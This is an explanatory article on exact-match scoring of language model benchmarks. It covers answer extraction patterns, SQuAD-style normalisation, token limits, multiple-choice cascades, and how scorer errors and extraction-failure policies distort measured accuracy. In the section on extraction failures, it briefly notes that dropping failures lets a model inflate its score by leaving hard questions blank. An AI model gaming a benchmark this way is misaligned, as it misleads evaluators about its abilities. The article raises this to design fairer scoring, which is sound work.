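# Exact-match scoring of language model answers: normalising options, yes/no labels and numbers, and how it goes wrong

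## What exact match compares, and the steps before the comparison

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with stored answers. Researchers put every question to a model, check each response against the stored answer and report the share the model got right. When answers are short (an option letter, a yes or no, a number, a few words from a passage), a program can check them. The simplest rule is exact match, which gives a score of 1 if the model's answer is identical to the stored one and 0 otherwise.

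Models usually return the answer within a longer text, often several paragraphs, so the program has to find the answer and tidy it before comparing it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, counts these steps as part of the benchmark's definition. That seems right, since changing any of them can change the reported accuracy even if the model stays the same.

### The formula

Call the response t and the gold answer, meaning the answer that the benchmark stores as correct, a. Extraction, E, finds the final answer inside the response. Normalisation, N, rewrites answers into a common form, for instance by putting everything in lower case. Then

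score(t, a) = 1 if N(E(t)) = N(a), and 0 otherwise.

N is applied to both the model's output and the gold answer, but E is applied only to the output, because the gold answer has no surrounding text to remove. The scorer is the program that extracts, normalises and compares, and accuracy is the average score over all questions. Some benchmarks store several gold answers to a question. For that case, *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) defines the score as the maximum over the gold answers, so a match with any one of them earns the full point.

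The order of steps varies little between toolkits. *Concepts & Architecture*, part of the manual for lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program that runs benchmarks, lists them as prompt, model, response, "filters" (extraction and clean-up) and scorer.

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, published more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each answered by a span of text from the article. They chose this design partly because such answers are easier to evaluate than free text. One question is where water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation, and the gold answer is "within a cloud".

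### Getting the answer into a fixed form

One way to get answers in a predictable form is to start the prompt with a few worked examples that all end in the same phrase, such as "The answer is 42". The model tends to continue the pattern, even if it hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

For models that follow instructions, it is more common to include a format instruction in the prompt, specifying the form the answer must take. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) uses three versions of the prompt. The "free" version has no format instruction. The "soft" version tells the model to end with "Final answer: X" and, for passage questions, adds that X must be an exact span from the text. The "strict" version tells the model to write only that line, so it cannot write out its reasoning first.

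Restricted decoding enforces an output format, which examples and instructions can't guarantee. At every step, the software running the model checks which tokens (the word pieces that a model writes one at a time) would keep the output valid under a schema, and blocks the rest. The schema might require a JSON object, a standard machine-readable record, with a single field called "answer". Extraction then only requires reading that field.

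The schema guarantees only the shape of the output. When Verma enforced one on function calls written by the model Qwen3-8B, the share of calls that a program could read rose from 84.5% to 100%, but the share that were correct rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Enforcement can also lower accuracy. On 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.5% when the prompt asked for JSON and 55.2% when the decoder forced it. Qwen3-8B lost 1.2 points under the same change. A schema may therefore replace extraction failures (responses in which the scorer finds no answer) with wrong answers, and how often it does so has to be measured for each model.

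### Generation, and where it stops

A response can end in three ways, each of which can go wrong: the model emits its end marker, writes a stop sequence specified in the benchmark's configuration, or reaches the token limit.

A sample task in lm-evaluation-harness' *custom metrics and filters* ends its prompt with "Answer:" and stops generation at the first line break. This works for a model that answers immediately, but if a model writes a line of working first, generation stops before it reaches the answer. Without a stop sequence, some models keep writing after their answer. For a benchmark of question-and-answer dialogues, *BOS Summary* (2026) takes the text after "Answer:" and deletes any part of the next turn that the model also wrote.

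The cap does the most visible damage. Suppose the response to the precipitation question runs "Droplets rise on the updraught until they meet ice crystals, which happens" and there the tokens run out. The model may well have been about to give the right answer, but the scorer has nothing to find. Verma measured the effect by running Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and changing only the cap:

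| Cap (tokens) | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

In the row for 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the responses finished, yet 51.55% scored as correct, so at least a tenth of the questions were scored correct on a response that hit the cap. Some of those responses presumably already contained the answer when the tokens ran out. The cut-off rate is therefore not an exact count of the answers lost.

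Reasoning models are the most likely to run out of tokens before they answer, because they write a long block of working first. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) reports that this usually happens when someone has copied the token limit from a set-up for models that don't write such a block. The working uses up the limit, no answer line appears, and the question scores zero. Even with a generous limit of 4,096 tokens, *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) found a small share of responses in which the reasoning had not ended, mostly because the model had started repeating itself.

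### Extraction

Suppose a model's response ends with "Final answer: Within a Cloud." Scorers mostly extract the answer with a regular expression, a pattern that describes text of a given shape. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues use `Final answer: \s*(.+)`, which finds "Final answer:", skips any white space and captures the rest of the line. Here it captures "Within a Cloud.", including the capitals and the full stop.

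If the model puts the label in bold, the raw text contains asterisks: `**Final answer**: within a cloud`. A reader sees the correct answer in the requested form, but the pattern doesn't match because two asterisks come between "answer" and the colon. It would also fail to match "final answer" in lowercase, unless the programmer had set it to ignore case.

A pattern can also match but capture the wrong string. An introductory example in lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* looks for "The answer is" and captures any run of digits, full stops and commas after it. From "The answer is 42." it captures "42.", including the full stop, so a correct answer scores 0 unless normalisation removes the stop. A later example on the same page fixes this by requiring the captured text to end in a digit.

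When the main pattern finds nothing, some scorers fall back on another method, usually a looser pattern. The scorer in *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models on mathematics, then searches for boxed expressions, for numbers and for phrases that sound like a conclusion. This recovers badly formatted answers but may pick up a number from the middle of the working.

If the fallback also fails, or there is none, the question normally counts as wrong. Under the *Scoring Policy* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, a response without the required pattern is incorrect and stays in the denominator. The software attaches a reason code to the response so that an analyst can tell a misformatted response from a wrong answer. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* also counts wrong answers, extraction failures and crashed requests separately, though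 all three lower accuracy equally. Without such counts, readers can't tell from a published accuracy figure how many of the failures were wrong answers.

### The SQuAD normaliser

For the clean-up that follows, the historical model is the official scoring script of SQuAD, of which Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, keeps a copy. The script applies four operations in a fixed order, to the extracted answer and the gold answer alike:

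| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| (as extracted) | Within a Cloud. |
| Put in lower case | within a cloud. |
| Delete punctuation | within a cloud |
| Replace "a", "an" and "the" with a space | within   cloud |
| Collapse runs of spaces | within cloud |

The gold answer "within a cloud" also becomes "within cloud", so the two strings are equal and the response scores 1. The script has to lower-case the text before removing articles, because its list of articles is in lower case and would miss "The".

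These rules suit short English phrases but work less well on other text. The script deletes punctuation without adding a space, so "well-known" becomes "wellknown" and no longer matches "well known", while "3.5" becomes "35" and does match "35". It deletes only the punctuation in the basic keyboard set, so it removes a straight apostrophe but keeps a curly one. For French, *FQuAD* (2020) had to use a different list of articles, from "le" and "la" to "aux". *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark on clinical nutrition in Indonesian, kept the English list and found that it turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin", so exact match cannot tell the two apart. The same rule deletes the option letter A in a multiple-choice test. Of the benchmark's 911 gold answers, 67 contain a standalone "a", and its next scoring script will not remove articles.

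The normaliser is still in use. *BOS Summary* applies it in 2026, and NVIDIA's *Scoring*, the manual of a current evaluation toolkit, describes an exact-match function with the same steps.

### Comparison

The last step tests whether two strings are identical, regardless of meaning. If the model had written "Final answer: inside a cloud", generation and extraction would both have worked, but "inside cloud" would not have matched "within cloud". The scorer would have marked a correct answer wrong, which is called a false negative.

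Exact match can reject a correct answer even when a question has several gold answers. Sekharan and colleagues describe a SQuAD question about the travelling salesman problem with three gold answers, all variations on "round trip through all sites in Milan". A model that replies "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is right but scores zero, because the gold answers differ only in where they begin and end. *PoTRE* (2026) reports that strict matching also rejected shorter correct answers, such as 7/5 when the gold answer was 1.4 and "Option I" when it was "I".

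Exact match also penalises people for how they word correct answers. In tests for *Quasar* (2017), another question-answering dataset, human participants lost the point for typing "0" where the gold answer was "zero". On SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues put human exact match at 77.0%, and most of the mismatches came from inessential words that one person included and another left out. Under a measure that gives partial credit for shared words, the human score was 86.8%. Much of the 23-point shortfall in exact match therefore came from differences in which words people included, not from misunderstanding the passage.

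Some functions with similar names apply a looser test. In Inspect's *Standard Scorers*, `exact` checks that the whole output equals the gold answer after normalisation. `match` by default checks only that the output ends with the gold answer, and `includes` checks only that the output contains it. `match` therefore gives a false positive, a wrong answer marked correct, when the gold answer is "Paris" and the response ends "certainly not Paris".

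### Scoring without reading any text

Multiple-choice tests can avoid extraction by using log-probability scoring, which doesn't require the model to write an answer. The scorer appends each option to the prompt, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the option's tokens, and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. Long options tend to get lower totals because they have more tokens, so lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* lists both the plain version and one that corrects for length.

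Log-probability scoring involves no written response that could be cut off or misread, but the scorer still has to read the probabilities at the right position. Verma gave Qwen3-14B 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. Generated answers scored 77.2%, and log-probability scoring with a plain prompt and five worked examples scored 75.8%. Verma also tried log-probability scoring with the question wrapped in the model's chat template, where the reply did not reliably start with the option letter. Reading the letters' probabilities at the first position of the reply then gave a score of 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

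### Why benchmarks still use exact match

Exact match takes very little compute, always gives the same response the same score, and is easy to audit, because anyone who doubts a score can read the rule and the two strings. Raschka, who writes about building and evaluating language models, gives much the same reasons for using such checks. Using a second model as judge adds computation, and its verdicts vary with the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Rules are also easy to rerun. The lm-evaluation-harness can apply several extraction rules to one stored set of responses and report a score for each, without calling the model again.

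Current evaluators still use pattern matching to extract answers where the answers allow it. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it uses regular expressions to extract answers on two multiple-choice benchmarks, one of about 6,000 questions and one of 1,730, and has a model grade free-text health conversations.

Raschka considers exact match suitable for questions whose answer has one canonical form, such as a classification label. Numbers may need a tolerance, and code is better run than compared. He adds that evaluators should settle the normalisation in advance and not adjust it after seeing the model's mistakes. This matters most when comparing several models, because a rule changed to accept the way one model writes its answers may not help the others.

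## How scoring errors change measured accuracy: the arithmetic

Simple arithmetic shows how far a scorer's mistakes move a model's score, and when they put the wrong model on top.

### A formula for measured accuracy

Let p be a model's true accuracy, the share of its responses that a careful reader would mark correct. Let m be the false-negative rate, the share of those correct responses that the scorer marks wrong. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of the remaining responses, with a wrong answer or none, that the scorer marks correct. A fraction p(1 − m) of all responses then earns the point fairly, and a fraction (1 − p)f earns it by mistake, so

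measured accuracy = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, with m at 5% and f at 10%. The scorer accepts 76 of the 80 correct responses and 2 of the 20 incorrect ones, so measured accuracy is 78%. The scorer has made six mistakes, but the score is only two points too low because the four wrong rejections are partly offset by the two wrong acceptances. A score close to the true accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the scorer marks individual responses correctly.

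*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation for language model judges, and it holds for any scorer that marks responses right or wrong. Subtracting p from both sides gives the bias, f − (m + f)p, which is zero when p equals f/(m + f), positive for weaker models and negative for stronger ones. In the paper's example, a judge with f at 30% and m at 10% overstates the accuracy of every model whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for every model above 75%.

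If a strict scorer never accepts a wrong answer, f is zero and the score can only be too low. The shortfall is mp, which grows with the true accuracy p. An m of 5% lowers the score by 4.5 points for a model whose true accuracy is 90%, but by only 2 points for one at 40%.

### When the ranking survives

If two models A and B have the same m and the same f, subtracting one formula from the other leaves

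measured gap = (1 − m − f) × true gap.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) calls the multiplier, 1 − m − f, the net detection rate and traces it to an index that Youden proposed for diagnostic tests in 1950. While m + f is below 1, the better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks. With m at 10% and f at 5%, a true gap of 8 points is measured as 6.8. If m + f were exactly 1, every model would get the same score, and above 1 the order would reverse.

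Unequal error rates offer no such protection:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| False-negative rate (m) | 15% | 2% |
| False-positive rate (f) | 0% | 0% |
| Measured accuracy | 68% | 70.6% |

Model A's true accuracy is 8 points higher than model B's, but its measured accuracy is 2.6 points lower. With B's false-negative rate fixed at 2%, A scores below B whenever A's false-negative rate is above 11.8%. When the true scores are closer, a much lower rate can erase the gap. If they are 80% and 79% and the scorer makes no mistakes on the weaker model, a false-negative rate of 1.25% on the stronger one makes their measured scores equal.

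Equal rates are a poor default assumption. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found extraction failures in 1.3% of responses from the largest Gemma-3 model and 47.4% from a small Llama-3 model. An extraction failure isn't always a false negative, since the answer that wasn't extracted may have been wrong, but with a difference this large, m could easily differ too.

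### Why a longer test doesn't help

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, so its scores have sampling error. For a measured accuracy s on n questions, the standard error is roughly the square root of s(1 − s)/n. Model A's 68% has a 95% margin of about 9 points either way on 100 questions, and about 0.9 points on 10,000. Adding questions narrows the interval around 68%, even though the true value is 80%. The scorer makes the same mistakes at the same rate on every new batch of questions, so they don't average out.

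A longer test can even make the problem worse by making a wrong ranking look reliable. On 100 questions, B's lead of 2.6 points would not be statistically significant. On 10,000, the same lead is almost four standard errors (treating the two runs as independent), so a significance test would support the wrong conclusion that B is the better model.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, first with each benchmark's original procedure and then with a standardised one. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. When the researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times, every shift of that size kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples, so chance variation in the questions doesn't explain the shifts. They can't be attributed to scoring alone, though, because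 the standardised procedure also changed prompts and token limits.

What does help is measuring the scorer's errors. Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which solves the accuracy formula for p:

p = (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − m − f).

For model A this gives 0.68/0.85, or 80%, and for model B 0.706/0.98, or 72%. Someone has to estimate m and f by marking a sample of responses by hand, and those estimates are themselves uncertain. By the variance formula in the same paper, 100 hand-marked correct responses would leave model A's corrected score uncertain by about 6.6 points either way, even with unlimited test questions. If the error rates differ between models, each model also needs its own sample. Past a certain test length, an hour spent marking responses reduces this uncertainty more than adding another thousand questions.

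### What to do with extraction failures

The formula assumes that the scorer marks every response. When the scorer can't extract an answer, someone has to decide how to mark the response. Suppose a model responds to 100 questions, and the scorer correctly marks 60 responses as right and 20 as wrong but can't extract an answer from the other 20.

| Treatment of the 20 failures | Calculation | Accuracy | Correct answers assumed among the 20 |
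|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 60/100 | 60% | 0 |
| Guess among ten options | (60 + 2)/100 | 62% on average | 2 |
| Guess among four options | (60 + 5)/100 | 65% on average | 5 |
| Drop from the total | 60/80 | 75% | 15 |

Suppose a model gives 100 responses, of which 80 are readable and 60 of those are correct. Measured accuracy can range from 60% to 75%, depending on how the 20 unreadable responses are treated. Counting them as wrong gives 60%. Dropping them gives 75%, which assumes that the model was right as often on them as on the readable ones. Anywhere from 0 to 20 of them could be correct, so the true accuracy lies between 60% and 80%. In general, if c is the share of all responses that are readable and correct, and u is the share that are unreadable, the true accuracy lies between c and c + u.

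Random guessing, which the MMLU-Pro scoring script uses as a fallback, adds u/k on average when there are k options. This gives unreadable answers an advantage over readable wrong ones. On a four-option test, a second model with 60 correct answers and 40 readable wrong ones would score 60%, five points below the model in the table, although it has just as many readable correct answers. A model that never produced a readable answer would average 25%. The guesses also add noise. With 20 guesses among four options, the standard deviation is about two points, so scoring the same file twice can give two results unless the programmer fixes the random seed.

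Dropping failures can distort accuracy far more. In one task from the audit by Berriche and colleagues, models match descriptions of software vulnerabilities to a catalogue of weakness types, and the original scorer leaves out unparseable answers. Gemma-4 gave two parseable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, so it scored 100.0%. Counting the failures as wrong gives 0.2%, which is no better as an estimate of what the model knows, because it scored 70.9% under the standardised procedure. With a failure rate of 99.8%, the bounds on accuracy run from 0.2% to 100%, and no choice of denominator can narrow them.

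Dropping failures instead of counting them as wrong raises measured accuracy by the failure rate times the accuracy on readable responses, so the effect is small when failures are rare and can never exceed the failure rate. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) drops them, but its scorer extracted an answer from 99.9% of responses, which limits the effect on the pooled score to about a tenth of a percentage point. On a short test, a few failures can still noticeably change the score. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy whose main comparison uses 137 questions, also drops them. It reports that counting the three unparseable replies as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5 by 1.2 points to 81.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.6 points to 73.7%.

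The main argument for counting failures as wrong is about incentives. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts them as wrong because this keeps the denominator the same for every model and prevents models from raising their scores by declining hard questions. In the worked example, a model that would have got 60 questions right and 40 wrong can raise its score from 60% to 75% under the dropping rule by leaving 20 of the wrong ones blank.

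When unparseable responses count as wrong, the score mixes knowledge with obedience to the format instruction. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset, acknowledges this but still counts them as wrong, then repeats its comparisons without them. Mistral 7B gave 2,771 unparseable responses on 38,377 documents and scored about three points higher when they were left out, while gpt-oss-20b gave only nine. Leaving them out did not reverse any of the study's comparisons between prompts. Reporting both figures takes almost no extra work and lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on the scoring rule.

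### Cut-off responses need their own count

A scorer can fail to extract an answer because the response is in the wrong format or because it hit the token limit. A misformatted response still contains an answer, which a person or a better pattern can recover from the stored text. A response cut off by the limit may not contain one, and then the only way to get an answer is to rerun the model with a higher limit.

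Separate counts also narrow the bounds. Suppose that 12 of the 20 failures above hit the limit and 8 were misformatted, and that a reader finds 6 correct answers among the 8. The model now has 66 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 12 unknown, so the true score lies between 66% and 78%. Someone who saw only a total of 20 failures would not know that an hour of reading could narrow the range from 20 points to 12.

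Cut-offs are also unlikely to be random. Harder questions tend to need longer working, so dropping cut-off responses tends to leave an easier test. Cut-offs depend on the token limit as well as the model, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without the limit. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports failure rates near zero in most of its settings, except for one 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics when the length was between 128 and 512 tokens.

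Requests that never reach the model are a further category. On one of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, the original limit of five tokens was below the minimum that GPT-5.4's provider accepted, so all 2,189 requests returned error messages. The scorer searched these messages for option letters, found a few by chance and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

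### Two studies with opposite policies

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran 31 models on 1,485 problems and counted extraction failures as wrong. Hakim reports that a hand check of 200 responses found 98.5% had been extracted correctly. This check supports the average score more than it supports the study's main finding, which concerns 115 problems on which small models beat large ones by 28.4 points on average.

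Based on the study's count of 11 large models, the gap on those problems is about 360 responses. An error rate of 1.5% over all 46,035 responses would mean about 690 errors. If most of them fell on large models in those 115 problems, they could produce the whole gap. That would be extreme clustering, and Hakim also read 100 failed responses from large models and classed 41% to 82% of them, depending on the dataset, as long but wrong reasoning, so many of the failures were real. Still, selecting problems on which large models score badly also selects any on which the scorer marks their answers incorrectly, and a pooled check of 200 responses can't rule out such problems.

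Hakim capped output at 512 tokens. Asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy on these problems by 26.3 points, and some of that gain may come from answers that had previously been cut off or hard to extract. Most of these models' earlier responses were probably complete, though, since their median length was 197 tokens.

In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic arithmetic tasks and say they excluded unparseable responses. They put the failure rate at 1.3% after checking 500 responses by hand. Of the failures, 47% gave contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens and 22% were breakdowns such as endless repetition of one character. These shares can't come from the 500 alone, since 1.3% of 500 is six or seven responses. They justify the exclusion by calling the failures "genuine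 model issues rather than parser limitations".

This reason better supports counting the response as wrong, because if the model is at fault, it has not answered the question. Exclusion makes more sense when the scorer is at fault and its failures are unrelated to whether the answer was right. The paper is also inconsistent about what it did, because its pseudocode appears to add every response to the total, which would count the failures as wrong.

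At 1.3%, the choice changes the average score by at most about a point. It could matter more for individual models, since the share of responses that followed instructions ranged from 47% for the smallest Llama model to above 99% for several others. It could matter most in the experiment that limited output to 1,024 tokens, where Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy fell from 72.23% to 53.48%. The model averaged 1,013.5 tokens under that limit, so most of its responses must have reached the limit or come very close. Without a count of the cut-off responses and a clear rule for scoring them, the 18.75-point drop could reflect wrong answers, missing answers, or numbers that the fallback extracted from unfinished working.

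## Multiple-choice answers: from text to an option

The gold answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, but exact match is still difficult because the scorer must extract the chosen option from the model's text. A model that picks option B may write "(B)", "**B**", "B) bank", just "bank", or "B, though C is close", and the scorer has to map each of these to one option or to none.

### The MMLU-Pro cascade

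Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, use a cascade, a series of patterns that the scorer tries in order until one matches. The format instruction tells the model to finish with "the answer is (X)". The paper describes two patterns, followed by a random choice among the options. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, quote the patterns from the benchmark's evaluation code, which tries one more before the random choice. The examples here are invented:

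| Step | Pattern | Reads correctly | Misreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed phrase | `answer is \(?([A-J])\)?` | "The answer is (B)." | "The answer is Helium." gives H |
| Looser phrase | `.*[aA]nswer:\s*([A-J])` | "Answer: B" | "Answer: Either B or C" gives E |
| Last isolated letter | `\b[A-J]\b(?!.*\b[A-J]\b)` | "So option B fits best." | "B, because the work done is 5 J." gives J |
| Random option | none | About one in ten, by luck | The rest |

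In this notation, `[A-J]` matches one capital letter from A to J, `\(?` matches an optional opening bracket, and `\b` matches the edge of a word. The pattern for the instructed phrase has no `\b` after the letter, so it matches the first letter of "Helium" as an option. If it also ignored case, it would extract C from "the answer is clearly". Adding `\b` after the letter fixes both errors, but a version that ignores case would still extract A from "the answer is a metal".

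The pattern for the last isolated letter accepts far more. With ten options, it also matches the pronoun "I", the J of joules and the C of "25 °C". By default in Python, the dot in a pattern doesn't match line breaks, so an ordinary search would return the last isolated letter on the first line that has one. The programmer has to change a setting to get the last one in the whole response.

This step also affects responses with no answer. Almost any English response contains a capital "I" or "A", so few would reach the random choice. For example, "I can't determine this from the data" scores as option I. Random guesses have a known expected score, as the arithmetic of guessing showed, but stray letters don't, because "A" and "I" appear in English much more often than "G".

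### How often the later steps matter

Nowak and colleagues ran a modified cascade on MMLU-Pro with 13 open models. They replaced the option letters with dashes and told the models to finish by repeating the chosen option word for word. The scorer searches for text after "answer is", then text after "answer:", then the wording of any option, using the last match at each step. If all of these fail, it takes the last sentence. It then uses a small embedding model, which converts similar texts to similar lists of numbers, to pick the option closest to the extracted text.

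These are the shares of responses, in percent, that each step handled for six of the models:

| Model | "answer is" | "answer:" | Option wording | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 99.75 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.57 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.81 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 3.30 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.82 | 3.42 | 1.12 | 3.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.75 | 2.73 | 3.74 | 9.78 |
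| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.75 | 1.92 | 8.24 | 17.09 |

For ten of the 13 models, matching the instructed phrase was enough to extract an answer from more than 95% of responses. Nowak and colleagues read some of the DeepSeek failures by hand and attributed them mainly to formatting, such as missing spaces. The pattern requires a space after "is", so it can't match "the answer isbank".

These figures measure how often the scorer used each step, and a step can match and still return the wrong option. The low failure rate is little evidence of correct extraction, because nearly every response has a last sentence to fall back on. The prompt asked for option text, so the shares may differ under MMLU-Pro's own prompt, which asks for a letter. The figures still give a rough upper limit on the error from the later steps. If the scorer always reads the instructed phrase correctly, those steps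 can change Nemotron-Cascade's accuracy by at most a quarter of a percentage point, and that of the DeepSeek model, which follows the answer format less reliably, by up to 27 points.

According to the notes to TIGER-AI-Lab's *MMLU-Pro* benchmark code, the choice of extraction method has a "minor impact" on results. This is plausible for models that nearly always use the requested phrase, but less so for the small Llama-3 model for which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues recorded extraction failures in 47.4% of MMLU-Pro responses.

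Other evaluators score MMLU-Pro with different rules. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) keeps the instructed phrase in its prompt, but its parser first looks for a letter at the start of one of the last five lines, as in "A." or "A:". The parser could therefore extract the wrong letter from a response that reviews the options line by line just before its conclusion. It makes an exception for "A: Let's think step by step", where A stands for "answer".

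A scorer also has to fit the prompt. The prompt in EvalScope's *mmlu pro*, a page from the manual of another evaluation toolkit, requires a last line of the form "ANSWER: [LETTER]". Neither pattern in Wang and colleagues' paper matches that line, because one needs "answer is" and the other needs the word "answer" to be lowercase after its first letter. The last-letter step in the code would usually still extract the answer, but under the paper's version, a model that followed EvalScope's instruction could score about 10%, the rate for random guessing.

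### First match or last match

When a response contains several letters, the scorer needs a rule for choosing one. *DISSECT* (2026), a benchmark of science questions with images, takes the first isolated capital letter from A to E. This works when the model answers first and explains afterwards, but it wrongly extracts A from "A closer look at the diagram shows (C)".

Taking the last letter suits models that reason before they answer, but it fails when an explanation follows the answer. For example, "The answer is (B). Options C and D ignore friction" is read as D. *Don't Blink* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, looks for the last letter in the final 300 characters before searching the whole text, which keeps out stray letters from earlier reasoning. This doesn't help with the friction example, since remarks about rejected options also tend to come near the end.

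Looking for the letter within a set phrase is safer than relying on its position alone. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, take the last match of the instructed phrase in the question's language. If a model writes "At first the answer is A, but the current flows the other way, so the answer is B," their rule gives B, while an ordinary search with MMLU-Pro's pattern gives A because it stops at the first match.

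Some scorers look for the last match in a response but fall back to the first. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) describes one that takes the last option after a Japanese word for "answer". If that fails, it tries a letter at the end of the text, and then the first isolated letter anywhere. This final step applies only to responses that didn't follow the expected form, where the first letter may belong to an option the model mentions only to reject.

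Accepting lowercase letters adds to the risk. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for running small models as agents, extracts the letter from the final answer, ignoring case and taking the first letter if there are several. It tries the option text only if it finds no letter. A rule like this could match the "a" in a final answer such as "a copper wire" to option A.

### Brackets, bold type and other alphabets

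Formatting is the least controversial thing to clean up. MMLU-Pro's pattern for the phrase models are told to use fails to match "The answer is **B**", because asterisks appear where the letter should be. It also fails when the B is inside a LaTeX box. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.evals.answer_parsing* deletes double asterisks, dollar signs and LaTeX's box and text commands before matching. It also converts the option letters used in Arabic, Bengali and Japanese tests to A, B, C and D.

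*SAHM* (2026), a benchmark on Arabic finance, also accepts spelled-out letter names and the numbers 1 to 4. These numbers can be ambiguous when the options are numbers too. If the options are A) 4, B) 3, C) 2 and D) 1, a reply of "3" could mean the third option, C, or the value 3, which is option B.

Models also commonly answer with a letter followed by the option's text. A scorer that compares whole strings rejects "B) bank" when the gold answer is "B", so the scorer needs to separate the label from the rest. *JMed48k* numbers its options and has a rule for replies like "3. Tryptophan", which accepts a valid label followed by a full stop and more text. Its scorer first checks whether the whole reply equals the text of an option. This order prevents an exact match such as "3.5 mg" from being read as option 3. A reply of "3.5 milligrams" would not match that option's text, so it could still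 be misread unless the label rule also requires a space after the full stop.

### Option text without a letter

Some evaluators ask for the option text instead of its label. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does so because models tend to favour certain labels whatever the question. Nowak and colleagues tested a related problem with 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four options and a randomly chosen gold answer, so guessing would score about 25%. They then put the gold answer in the same position in the question and the five worked examples. When the options had letters, some models had median scores above 95%, evidently by copying the position from the examples. When the options had dashes and models answered with the full option text, the medians fell by between 12.5% and 52%, depending on the model.

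Picking a letter also takes a skill separate from knowing the answer. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports that Chinchilla 7B, a mid-sized DeepMind model, beat chance on MMLU only when the scorer used the text of the options and not their letters. On an artificial task that needed no factual knowledge, only the ability to find the option containing a given token, the 70-billion-parameter version was the only one of three to beat chance. (The three MMLU implementations behind a later leaderboard dispute also differed in what they scored.)

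Matching on option text avoids the letter problem but is harder to do. The study of culture-sensitive neurons takes the last option mentioned in the output, so "Paris, not Lyon" is scored as Lyon. *Don't Blink* uses the last option text mentioned only when it finds no letter, so an answer of "vitamin C" may be scored as option C without its text being checked.

Looser matching catches small changes in wording but can confuse options that look alike. *EffGen* falls back on a fuzzy match with the option text. For short answers outside multiple choice, it accepts strings within two edits of each other, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one character. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" are two edits apart, so a scorer that applied this tolerance to options would have to pick the nearest option rather than accept any within two edits.

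Matching by embedding similarity also accepts synonyms, but whether it makes scores more stable depends on the benchmark. Across the five benchmarks of Nowak and colleagues, asking for option text and matching it by similarity cut the variance of accuracy across option orders to about a third on average. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten closely related options, the variance ratio averaged 0.99, practically no change.

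### When the letter and the text disagree

Suppose the question is where people deposit money, option B is "bank", and the model writes "C. bank". A scorer that compares letters marks this wrong, while one that compares the option text marks it right. Most readers would guess that the model selected the right option and gave it the wrong letter, though it could also have selected C and copied the wrong text.

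When a reply's label and text point to different options, the order of the rules often determines which one counts, without anyone having made that choice deliberately. As described, *JMed48k*'s label rule returns 3 for "3. Tryptophan" without checking that tryptophan is option 3, and the comparison with the full option text can't match because the reply also contains the number. *Don't Blink* also gives the letter priority. The option-text method of Nowak and colleagues would probably pick the option that the words name.

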